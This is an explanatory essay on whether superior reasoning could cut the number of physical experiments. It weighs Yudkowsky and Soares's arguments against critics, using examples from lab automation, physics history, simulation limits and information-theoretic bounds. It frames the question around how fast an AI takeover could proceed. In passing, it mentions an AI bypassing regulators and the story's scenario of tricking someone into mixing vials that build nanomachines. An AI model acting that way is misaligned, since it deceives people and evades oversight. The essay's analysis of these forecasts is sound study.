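# Whether more thinking can reduce the number of physical experiments

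## What counts as an iteration, and what thinking could change

A physical iteration is one round of making something, testing it and learning from the result before choosing what to make next. Engineers often call this cycle design-build-test, and drug chemists often call it design-make-test-analyse. A new medicine, computer chip or engine normally takes many rounds because its inventors cannot predict from theory alone how it will behave. They spend part of each round studying the last result and deciding what to try next, and the rest building, waiting and measuring.

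Better reasoning might remove some of these rounds, shorten them, or only speed up the thinking between them. The difference matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because many accounts of a rapid takeover by AI systems include physical steps, such as developing and building new technology, whose duration affects the speed of the takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that thinking can replace many experiments. The turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy argues in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that physical work limits the gain. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a mixture that varies by task and field.

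### The cycle in a kitchen

*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes how a group at Google ran the whole cycle to find a good chocolate chip cookie recipe at the company's Pittsburgh office. In the design step, a program called Vizier fitted a statistical model to the scores of all the recipes so far and proposed new ones with the largest expected improvement under the model. The team then mixed the dough and baked about 20 cookies of each recipe. In the late afternoon, volunteers tasted them and scored each against a control cookie, and the scores went back into the model before the next baking day.

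On the first day Vizier had no scores to work from, and it chose six recipes at random within the permitted amounts of sugar, salt, vanilla and chocolate. On later days it used the earlier results. The bakers also learned as they went. They widened some of the ranges when the best cookies seemed to be near a limit, and they added orange extract and then cayenne pepper to the possible ingredients.

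The Pittsburgh team tested 90 recipes over eight baking days, typically 12 at a time. Recipes baked on the same day could not be based on one another's scores, so by the definition above this was 90 tests in about eight rounds, although Kochanski and colleagues call each recipe a round of experimentation. The project then moved to Google's headquarters in California, where three bakeries each made one recipe per baking day, so testing only 54 recipes took about 18 rounds. Each round also lasted longer, because the dough spent a night in the refrigerator before baking.

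### Four quantities

The cookie project has four quantities that discussions of research speed often conflate: the number of tests, the number of rounds that must happen in sequence, the thinking time in each round, and the physical time in each round. One can change without the others changing. For example, California had fewer tests than Pittsburgh but more rounds.

Automated laboratories push the first two much further apart. Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI, to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six months, but in only six rounds. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives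 a higher total, more than 36,000 mixtures, for the same number of rounds.)

The same project shows that much of the physical time can be spent outside the test itself. The mixtures had to incubate for about 20 hours, so six incubations in a row take five days. During the project's other months, robots filled and read hundreds of plates. People prepared and loaded the reagents, reformulated some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed, and improved the cell extract on which the reactions depend.

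In *Query Matters*, Williams, Pickett and colleagues (2026) simulated a drug project in which a program repeatedly chose molecules, obtained a score for each and updated its predictions. One round of 10 molecules took about 37.5 minutes of computing. They estimate that chemists would need at least 13 days to do the same round physically, because six reaction steps would take a day each and the laboratory assay would then take a week. On those figures, the computing takes about 0.2 per cent as long as the physical work, so faster computing would save almost no time.

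Using fewer, larger rounds would save a lot of time. The program added 1,500 molecules, either in 150 rounds of 10 or in 30 rounds of 50, and Williams and colleagues found no notable difference in performance. At 13 days a round, the first schedule would take 1,950 days. The second would take 390 if chemists could make 50 molecules in the time they need for 10. However, no chemist made the molecules, which is a serious weakness of the comparison. A docking score, a computed estimate of how well a molecule fits its target protein, replaced the assay, and such scores often agree poorly with laboratory measurements.

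### The time formula

A simple formula ties three of the quantities together:

total time = rounds × (thinking time + physical time)

*Bridging the Gap* (Beal, 2015) uses a version of it for the engineering of living cells. The paper adds the times for design, building and testing to get the length of one cycle, then multiplies by the number of cycles. The number of tests is not in the formula, but it can affect the result indirectly, because testing more designs per cycle may reduce the number of cycles a project needs or may make each cycle longer.

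Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and four weeks of making and testing. It takes 60 weeks. The table gives the effect of several changes.

| Change | Rounds | Thinking per round | Physical time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 60 weeks |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 10 | about 20 minutes | 4 weeks | about 40 weeks |
| Half as many rounds | 5 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 30 weeks |
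| Half as many rounds, thinking near zero | 5 | near zero | 4 weeks | about 20 weeks |
| Half as many rounds, half the physical time, thinking near zero | 5 | near zero | 2 weeks | about 10 weeks |

Thinking a thousand times faster makes this project only about 1.5 times faster. Halving the number of rounds helps more, even with no gain in thinking speed. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up a fraction *f* of a job can never make the whole job more than 1/(1 − *f*) times faster if the rest does not speed up. Thinking takes up a third of each round here, so the limit is 1.5. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes the same point with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour.

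Beal also concludes from the multiplication that design matters more over a whole project than it seems to in a single cycle. In one cycle of cell engineering, design might take minutes or hours, while building and testing take days or weeks. But a poor design choice can waste an entire cycle, including all the building and testing in it, and Beal attributes that waste to design. Thinking can therefore matter a great deal even when it takes up hardly any of the time.

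The formula treats all rounds as equally long, but a project may begin with tests that take a day and end with trials that take years. It also assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends, although a team can work on the next design while the last one is still being tested. When stages overlap, some of the thinking already adds no time to the project, so faster thinking saves even less than the table shows.

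### Faster thinking, better thinking and more simulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways a machine might out-think people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

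In the time formula, faster thinking directly reduces only thinking time. Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds, by choosing better tests or interpreting each result more fully. It can also reduce physical time, if the thinker devises a quicker test.

Faster thinking may still provide some of the benefits of better thinking. A team that thinks 1,000 times faster could keep the two weeks between tests and fit about 38 years of thought into each gap. The project would still take 60 weeks unless the extra thought reduced the number of rounds. If the team instead used its speed to shorten the gaps, the project would take 40 weeks, so to beat that, the extra thought would have to cut the ten rounds to six. Whether decades of thought about the same data can do that depends on how much more the team can learn from the data. If two hypotheses fit every existing result equally well and seem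 equally likely beforehand, the team can only tell them apart by devising a test whose result would differ between them and then running it.

The simulated drug project is a small example of how better choices can improve results without a faster computer or more molecules. Williams and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next molecules to test, keeping the numbers of tests and rounds fixed. One rule picked the molecules with the best predicted scores. Another picked those with the most uncertain predictions, so the program learned more about unfamiliar kinds of molecules. By the end, 37 of the 50 molecules ranked highest under the second rule were in the best 1 per cent of all those scored. The first rule did far worse. These results again concern docking scores, not real drugs.

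More computing power for simulation is separate from either kind of thinking. A simulation computes what a physical system would do, and can replace a test if it is accurate enough. Its speed depends on the hardware and the method of calculation. A mind that thought 1,000 times faster than a human engineer but had the same computers would wait just as long for a simulation, unless it found a more efficient way to calculate.

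Something like this already happens in entirely digital research. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes software agents that run experiments on recommender systems, the programs that select which products or posts a user sees. Without the agents, a researcher spends hours to days working on each idea. The agents do most of that work, but training a full-sized system to test an idea still takes days.

### Finding a design and proving that it works

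Discovering a design that works and proving it reliable can require very different amounts of testing. Discovery can end with one success, but proof of reliability requires that the design keep working for as long as people need it, in the conditions where they will use it.

Even the cookie experiments raise this problem. The best-rated recipe in Pittsburgh contained 108 grams of sugar, while the statistical model's estimated optimum after all 90 tests was 262 grams. In California, the best-rated recipe had half as much cayenne as Pittsburgh's, and the model's optimum had almost none. The baking method, the tasters and the setting had all changed, so nobody can tell which made the difference. The Pittsburgh bakers found a recipe that their colleagues liked, but they didn't show that people elsewhere would like it.

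The protein project had a physical version of the same problem. Smith and colleagues re-tested their best mixtures in other vessels. The cheapest one made about 3 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.3 in the tiny wells of the screening plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. Changing the vessel raised the yield in this case, but it could as easily have lowered it. OpenAI cautions that the work covered a single protein, and that nobody has yet shown that the savings extend to others.

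Showing that a part is reliable can take many tests even when none of them fails. If tests are the only evidence, 95 per cent confidence that a part fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. Knowledge of how the part works can reduce that number, and so can a harsher test that brings out faults sooner. Many of the trials can also run at the same time, so they add tests but hardly any rounds. Slow failures are harder to bring out quickly, because a part that wears out in its fifth year, or a drug that does harm after long use, may show no problem for months.

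Duraisamy therefore lists verification as a separate bottleneck from insight and experiment. A new airliner needs thousands of hours of physical tests, and its makers also have to convince regulators. He supposes, for illustration, that AI could speed up perhaps 30 per cent of the work in aviation, which by Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times. An AI system acting without permission could ignore the regulators, but it would find unreliability harder to ignore, because a plan with ten steps that each work nine times in ten succeeds only about a third of the time.

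### Kinds of evidence

No one has observed a mind far beyond human ability working on a physical problem, so all the evidence is indirect. Arguments and thought experiments address such a mind directly, but they depend heavily on the choice of examples from the history of science. Mathematical results can set a minimum number of tests for any reasoner, given what it knows at the start and what each test can reveal. Controlled laboratory comparisons measure how many tests today's algorithms save.

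Other evidence comes from industry and scientific practice. The release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, suddenly gave biologists much better predictions, and researchers can study what happened to laboratory work afterwards. Companies have tested computer-designed molecules in laboratories and in patients. Surveys of chip makers record how often a new chip needs a second or third production attempt, and the histories of aircraft, cars and rockets show where simulation has replaced prototypes.

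These results could underestimate or overestimate how many rounds of experiments a much more capable mind would save. A better reasoner may save more rounds than present algorithms do. But researchers tend to try these algorithms on problems with a clear score and a known list of ingredients, like the cookies, and much of the difficulty in building something new is finding out what to measure.

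## The argument that thought can replace experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that a superhuman reasoner could do without experiments altogether. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they accept that even a civilisation of very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. But they expect it to wait far less than most people imagine, partly because it could devise quicker tests, and partly because it could often work out the answer from observations that somebody has already made. The claim about old observations is the bolder one, and it rests on four premises:

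- Observations carry evidence about questions that nobody had in mind when making them.
- People extract only a small part of that evidence.
- A better reasoner would extract more, and so could rule out more wrong answers before running any test.
- For many questions, the existing evidence is enough to rule out every answer but one.

People do overlook what their own records contain. Galileo drew Neptune in his notebook in 1612, more than two centuries before astronomers recognised it as a planet. But it is much harder to show that old records often contain enough to settle a question.

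An inventor also needs to know how an unbuilt object would behave. If the relevant physical laws are known, a good enough reasoner might calculate this instead of building the object and watching it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI systems that learned to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation.

Proponents also point out that people already think more and test less when tests become expensive. Software engineers can change a program easily, so they constantly try things and fix what breaks. Engineers who build space probes get one launch, so they spend much longer getting the design right. This is good evidence that engineers can manage with fewer trials in the final setting. It is weaker evidence that they can manage with fewer tests overall, because probe builders test parts on the ground for years and use components that flew on earlier missions.

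### What Einstein had to work with

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as a curvature of space and time. In May 1919, Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested the theory by having astronomers photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse to see how far the Sun's gravity bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the photographs, because the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists discounted this success because the measurements were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think the rule that only new observations count protects people who are prone to hindsight and wishful thinking, and that a better reasoner would not need it.

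They have a good case about Mercury. The point at which the planet comes closest to the Sun moves round by about 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory can explain. In November 1915 Einstein derived that figure from his equations, which contained no adjustable number that he could have used to force the agreement. Such a match is strong evidence for the theory, whether the theory or the measurement came first.

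However, Einstein had more data than the example suggests. Urbain Le Verrier had found the anomaly in 1859 from records going back to 1697 of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun. By 1890, Loránd Eötvös had shown with a sensitive balance that gravity pulls on different materials in proportion to their inertia, to about one part in 20 million. Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein’s Speed* describes how this proportion leads to curved spacetime. If gravity accelerates everything equally, it behaves like a form of inertia, so the Earth should be following the straightest available path around the Sun, which is possible only if spacetime there is curved. The new theory also had to agree with special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, which drew on decades of experiments with light and electricity. Einstein used few numbers, but other people had done a great deal of physical work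 to obtain them.

Several wrong theories fitted part of this evidence. The table compares the predictions of the main theories of gravity, in arcseconds.

| Theory | Mercury's extra shift per century | Bending of light at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 0.87, if light falls as matter does |
| Einstein and Marcel Grossmann's draft theory, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| Gunnar Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
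| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |

The draft theory and Nordström's theory both agreed with special relativity and Eötvös's result, but neither explained Mercury's orbit. Others explained the orbit without a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier proposed an undiscovered planet, Hugo von Seeliger proposed dust near the Sun, and Asaph Hall found that gravity would give the right orbit if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. At least five wrong accounts were therefore each consistent with some of the facts. By the end of 1915, only general relativity explained all the facts without a specially chosen planet, cloud or exponent.

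Even then, the data did not rule out every rival theory. In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published a theory with an extra constant, and for some values of that constant its predictions are almost the same as Einstein's. Physicists have needed more precise measurements to narrow the range of possible values.

The history of the light-bending prediction also complicates the example. The online supplement puts eight years between theory and test, but Einstein finished the theory less than four years before the eclipse. The eight-year figure is right only if counted from 1911, when he first published a value for the bending, which was half the correct one. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending in August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped it. Einstein still believed the draft theory at the time. He later found the error without an eclipse measurement, which supports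 Yudkowsky and Soares, but a good measurement in 1914 would have shown him that he was wrong more than a year earlier.

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky gives a more general argument for trusting Einstein before the eclipse. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, because each bit can at best halve the number of candidates and 2^27 is about 134 million. Anyone who finds the right equations must therefore have had that much evidence already. It would be an odd coincidence to have just enough to find the equations but too little to be confident in them, so Einstein probably had much more than he needed to find them.

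The economist Robin Hanson replied beneath the essay that most theorists wrongly believe they are right, so Einstein may have used the same process and been lucky. If thousands of theorists guess, one of them can be right without good grounds, and historians will remember that one. Einstein's record somewhat supports Hanson, because Einstein defended the incorrect draft theory for about two years. His later confidence may well have been justified, but his being right is not enough to show that.

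Engineers who are unsure which theory is right can sometimes build something that works under either. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the designers of the GPS satellites allowed for the possibility that the clocks would not behave as Einstein's theory predicted. An early test satellite, launched in 1977, carried a relativity correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They ran the clock without it for about 20 days, found the drift that the theory predicted, and then switched the correction on. This design removed the risk of a failed mission, though it also served as a test of the theory. The engineers also had only two possibilities to prepare for, whereas the designer of a new drug may face thousands.

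### The message in the stars

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the argument with humans as the fast thinkers. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness one at a time, about once a second. After a month and a half they have delivered 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell. The grid is a single picture from another universe. The senders live so slowly that ten years pass on Earth before the next picture arrives.

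Scientists spend the decade on the first picture and end up with two main theories. One holds that the grid is a flat view of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under simple rules. The second picture fits the five-dimensional theory and looks nothing like what the automaton theory predicted. Physicists then work out equations for how the objects move. They have to make a major change to the equations after the third picture, but learn little from the fourth. From the fifth onwards, the pictures look almost exactly as expected.

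Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though he does not say that it would believe the theory.

A story cannot be evidence that such inferences are possible, because its author decides which guesses turn out right, but it does make clear what the claim requires. Even in the story, ten years of analysis by the best minds on Earth could not determine which of the two theories was right, while the first 128 bits of the next picture were enough to do so. Thinking greatly reduced the number of observations the physicists needed, but they still needed three pictures before their theory became stable.

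At the end of the story, the humans read a few of the aliens' physics papers, solve the alien version of protein folding, and trick someone into mixing vials whose contents assemble into tiny machines. The machines work the first time, though the story gives no argument that they would. By then the humans have the results of the aliens' own experiments, so they are no longer reasoning from pictures alone.

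### Three frames of an apple

The webcam claim drew a long reply from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* argues against a stronger claim than the one in the story, that the frames would make Newton's or Einstein's theory probable. It grants that a very capable reasoner could infer from two frames of a turning apple that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and that a third frame would let the reasoner consider acceleration. But the returns fall quickly, and frame 21 shows almost nothing new.

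A more basic difficulty is that a webcam cannot detect the attraction between all masses that makes Newton's theory distinctive. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre in ten seconds, roughly the width of ten atoms, and a slight draught would move them much further. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetical slip, which does not affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish detected this attraction in the laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents.

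Other explanations fit the video just as well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, which looks far-fetched to someone who has seen only the apple. titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by computer programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

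The spaceship explanation helps Yudkowsky's weaker claim. Einstein began from the idea that a person in a closed room cannot distinguish gravity from steady acceleration, so a reasoner that thought of the spaceship would have found one of his starting points. It could then invent general relativity as a piece of mathematics, but it would find no reason in the video to prefer that theory to the others.

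Some readers objected that titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default. Both theories predict the same fall for an apple, so the frames fit both equally well, and a mind with better mathematics might find Einstein's more natural. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and is easier to compute. A reader replied that ease of computing is a poor measure of how simple a law is. Neither side proposed a way to settle this from the video. The choice would depend on which kind of simplicity the reasoner preferred, and many elegant theories have turned out to be false.

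titotal also acknowledges that no real AI would be so short of information. A system that can read the internet can look up general relativity, along with every other physical law that matters for ordinary technology. Its difficulty would be using those laws to make something that works.

### Limits on what intelligence can buy

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) treats intelligence as one input among several and asks how much adding more of it would help if the others stayed the same. He names five things that limit the gain. Cells, animals and machinery operate at limited speeds. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and human habits restrict what an AI may do or can persuade people to do. Physics also sets absolute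 limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei thinks that intelligence can loosen many of these limits over time, for example by developing a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. He predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. This figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and he runs a company that sells AI. He imagines millions of AI systems that each work much faster than a person, yet he predicts a speedup of only about ten times because he expects physical constraints to cancel out most of the gain in thinking speed.

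*Contra EY*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, is more pessimistic. It responds to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders custom proteins online and gets someone to mix them, and the mixture then builds microscopic factories. The post points out Yudkowsky's unstated assumption that the AI could make all this work without the trial and error that human inventors need.

The post then looks at how long inventions have taken. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna produced its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but both drew on decades of earlier work. Technologies with little earlier work to draw on took far longer. It took 36 years to get from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine, and 63 years from an early submarine to one that sank a warship. The post concludes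 that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of human labour.

These histories do not support so firm a number, because they give the total time, including years when inventors lacked money, customers or the right idea, and not the number of rounds of testing. Some of the dates are also questionable. The post puts the first mass-produced aeroplane 27 years after the Wright brothers started work, but factories built aircraft by the thousand in the First World War. Prior knowledge made the vaccine's design very fast, but regulators did not authorise it until December 2020, after months of trials in people.

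The post also cites weaknesses AlphaFold had in 2022, such as its inability to handle small molecules bound to a protein. AlphaFold 3 began to predict many of those interactions in 2024, so simulation's current inability to do something is poor evidence that it never will.

### Whether competence needs practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that most skills require practice in the real world, so AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre would not become good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An isolated AI could keep raising its scores on tests of a skill without getting better at the skill, and would have no way to notice.

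Much of Reed's argument is about missing data. Computer code is the product of a programmer's work, so an AI trained on code learns from the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has advice and commentary but no record of someone doing the job step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example does not help when there are none. He adds that some information does not exist until people act. For example, nobody can know which product customers will prefer until they start buying.

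Reed warns that his claims are bombastic, and they are stronger for some problems than for others. A company that wants to know what customers will pay has to offer them something. But physical law already determines whether two compounds react, and chemists may have published closely related results. Reed's argument therefore applies more strongly to plans that depend on markets, politics or war than to the design of a molecule.

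An earlier LessWrong essay, *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, argues that practice is not essential. It defines a skill as knowing which action is likely to achieve a given goal in a given environment. Someone who knew exactly how the environment worked could work out the right action for the goal, so practice would add no information. For example, a person who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good opening move without playing a game. On this account, people practise because it is usually the easiest way to find out how an environment works.

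Research on human experts fits this account. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews evidence that practice improves performance only when people get good feedback. Weather forecasters, who learn quickly whether they were right, become skilled, while stockbrokers and parole officers do not reliably improve despite long experience. This suggests that the useful part of experience is the information in it, which a reasoner could in principle obtain in another way.

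But the essay assumes knowledge of how the environment works, which the inventor of a new technology lacks. Readers raised this objection at once, and one noted that the essay gave no example of a major engineering breakthrough made without hands-on trials. Another described a worn pinball table. Thinking about a photograph of the table, however long, would not reveal every dent in the surface or weak spring in the bumpers, although a scanner might need far fewer runs of the ball than a human player would need games.

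The author agreed that somebody has to gather this information. He said an engineer could build a rocket that works the first time after learning the relevant physics from small experiments that look nothing like a rocket, although this would usually cost far more than testing prototypes. This is a substantial concession, because it replaces the claim that a reasoner needs no tests with the claim that its tests need not involve the finished product. He still thinks existing data may be enough for more than people suppose, and cites AlphaFold, which found a pattern in protein data that biologists had failed to find. However, that data consisted of well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century.

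Another reader described the remaining disagreement as whether 500 years of research could be compressed into five weeks or into 50 years. The answer depends on which facts are missing in each field and how long they take to collect, so philosophical argument about practice cannot settle it.

Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that existing records may lack the necessary facts because they mostly show which things occur together, while an inventor needs to know what happens when somebody changes something. The inventor can learn that by intervening in the world or by using a reliable causal model of it. Michael Faraday, for instance, discovered by experiment that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current, decades before James Clerk Maxwell wrote the equations that would have predicted it.

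Duraisamy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. This adds little here, because the theorem concerns mathematical proof and does not imply that designing an engine takes ten experiments rather than one. The Faraday example is more useful, but physicists now have Maxwell's equations, so a modern engineer can calculate a motor's behaviour before building it. The question for new technology is how often engineers can do this using known laws.

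### Calculating instead of building

Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter extremely well, but three main obstacles can keep them from using those laws to predict what a particular piece of matter will do.

**The difficulty of exact calculation.** The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, so engineers would like to calculate it for materials that nobody has made. In principle they could do this by solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. But electrons repel one another, so the equation has to describe all of them together.

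If a program divides space into 10 points along each of three directions, one electron can be at any of 1,000 points. Two electrons have a million combinations of positions, and *N* electrons have 10 to the power 3*N*. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Listing every combination would take 10 to the power 84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

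Physicists usually use density functional theory instead, which works with the overall density of the electrons rather than every combination of their positions. This makes the problem manageable, but one term in the theory has no known exact form that a computer can use, so physicists approximate it. When a material has ten times as many electrons, the simplest version, the local density approximation, takes about 1,000 times as long, and a more accurate method called GW takes about 10,000 times as long. If the simple method needs one minute for 100 electrons on a given supercomputer, the times grow roughly as follows.

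| Electrons | Local density approximation | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Programmers have since found versions of GW whose computing time grows more slowly, so these figures describe only the standard method. More computing time also does not guarantee a correct answer. The local density approximation often gives half the true band gap or less. Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev tested an improved form of GW in 2006. Many of its results were very good, but it was still wrong by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

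Inaccurate calculations can still save many tests. A company with thousands of candidate materials can discard most of them after a rough calculation and make only the most promising. A designer can also allow a margin for error. If the energy needed to break a chemical bond is uncertain by 5 per cent, a machine that applies 10 per cent more than the estimate will still work. An AI could also choose only designs that are easy to calculate. This is probably the best reply to the argument that accurate calculations take too much computing, since an inventor needs only one design that works and does not have to predict every design. The reply fails if all the useful designs depend on effects that are hard to calculate.

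Machine learning has made chemical calculations much faster. In May 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms, which took about six billion processor-hours to produce. According to the laboratory, a neural network trained on such data can give results of similar quality about 10,000 times faster. That allows chemists to simulate larger systems for longer, but the network also reproduces the errors of the original calculations, and it may do worse on chemistry unlike its training data.

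Researchers at Microsoft tried to reduce the errors in density functional theory by training a network called Skala, also published in 2025, to supply the theory's unknown term. They trained it on results from slower, more accurate methods. For the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms, Skala's error was about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists regard as the standard for useful predictions. An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier would still change its predicted speed at room temperature about fivefold. Small molecules are also easier to simulate than a crystal with defects or a protein in a living cell. So far, approximate simulation with these programs takes much less computation and is somewhat more accurate, but it is still not exact.

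**Chaos.** In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows by a constant factor in each unit of time. If the error grows tenfold in a time *T*, a forecast remains useful for

*T* × log₁₀(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely therefore extends the prediction by only one *T*. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements ten times more precise would extend the forecast by less than a week. Real forecasts gain less, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster.

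Suppose every bounce in a pinball machine multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. If a player knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre, the error after four bounces is about six centimetres, which is wider than the ball. Knowing the position a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces. Better reasoning would soon stop improving the forecast, because only a better measurement could reduce the initial error.

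Sotala accepts that extending many kinds of forecast requires exponentially more measurements, but points out that this does not show people are already close to the limit. Inventors can also avoid chaos or control it. A pilot does not need to predict every gust, because the pilot or autopilot can correct the course in flight. Machines that respond to feedback need much less prediction, as long as the corrections come faster than the errors grow.

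Even a perfect simulation gives the wrong answer if it starts from the wrong facts. A cubic centimetre of pure silicon at room temperature contains about 10 billion electrons that are free to carry a current. Replacing one silicon atom in ten million with phosphorus raises that to about 5 million billion, roughly 500,000 times as many. Someone who knew all of physics but not the sample's purity could not predict how well it would conduct electricity.

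Manufacturers deal with this by purifying the silicon and then adding impurities in measured amounts, so they know its composition. Biologists have much less control over what they start with. A typical person's genome differs from the standard reference at four or five million places. A laboratory can read those differences, but a patient's medical record will not include the state of every tissue or the mixture of bacteria in the gut, and any of these might change how a drug works.

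Social plans have the same weakness. Reed spends weeks planning his turns for *Twilight Imperium*, a complicated board game that takes about 12 hours, but his plan is nearly useless by about the fifth minute because he could not know what the other players would do. A cleverer planner would do better by learning about their habits and preparing for more possibilities. But if a password is the name of a stranger's first cat, and nothing available to the planner depends on that name, no amount of thought will recover it. *That Alien Message* also accepts that an observation gives no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

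## The least number of experiments a problem allows

For some problems, mathematicians can calculate the minimum number of tests that any reasoner would need, however intelligent. This number depends on how many answers are possible, how much each test can reveal and what the reasoner already knows.

Suppose a problem has *M* possible answers, exactly one of them right, and every test has *k* possible results. One test divides the answers into at most *k* groups, one for each result. Two tests divide them into at most *k*² groups, and *n* tests into at most *k*ⁿ. A reasoner can only be sure of identifying the right answer if every answer ends up in a group of its own, so *k*ⁿ must be at least *M*. This means that

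*n* ≥ log *M* ÷ log *k*

Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes at least 10 yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible combinations of results. The same calculation gives Yudkowsky's figure of 27 bits for picking one theory out of 100 million.

### Twelve coins and a balance

In a well-known puzzle, one of twelve identical-looking coins is a fake that weighs slightly more or less than the others. The solver must use a two-pan balance to find the fake and say whether it is heavy or light. There are 24 possibilities, because each of the twelve coins could be a heavy fake or a light one. Each weighing has three possible results, because either pan can sink or the two can balance. Three weighings can therefore distinguish up to 27 possibilities, but two can distinguish only nine, so nobody can guarantee a solution in two.

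Three weighings are enough, but only if the first leaves no more than nine possibilities, whatever its result. If three coins are weighed against three and they balance, the fake is one of the other six and could be heavy or light, which leaves 12 possibilities. Weighing five against five can leave 10, while weighing four against four always leaves eight.

Suppose coins 1 to 4 outweigh coins 5 to 8. Then either one of the first four is heavy or one of the second four is light. The solver next puts coins 1, 5, 6 and 7 on the pan that sank, and coin 8 with three of the unweighed coins, which must be genuine, on the other pan. If the same pan sinks again, coin 1 is heavy or coin 8 is light. If the other pan sinks, coin 5, 6 or 7 is light. If the pans balance, coin 2, 3 or 4 is heavy. One more weighing can separate the two or three possibilities that remain. If the first weighing balances instead,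 the solver compares three of the four unweighed coins with three genuine ones, which also leaves at most three possibilities.

A solver who just compared the coins in pairs might need seven weighings. Careful planning reduces that to three, and more thinking cannot reduce it further.

The formula gives a minimum that the available tests may not be able to reach. Thirteen coins have 26 possibilities, fewer than 27, yet three weighings cannot guarantee a full solution. Weighing four coins against four can leave 10 possibilities among the five unweighed coins, and weighing five against five can also leave 10, one more than the two remaining weighings can distinguish. Three weighings are enough if the solver has an extra coin known to be genuine. The solver can first weigh five suspects against four suspects and the genuine coin, which leaves nine possibilities if either pan sinks and eight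 if they balance.

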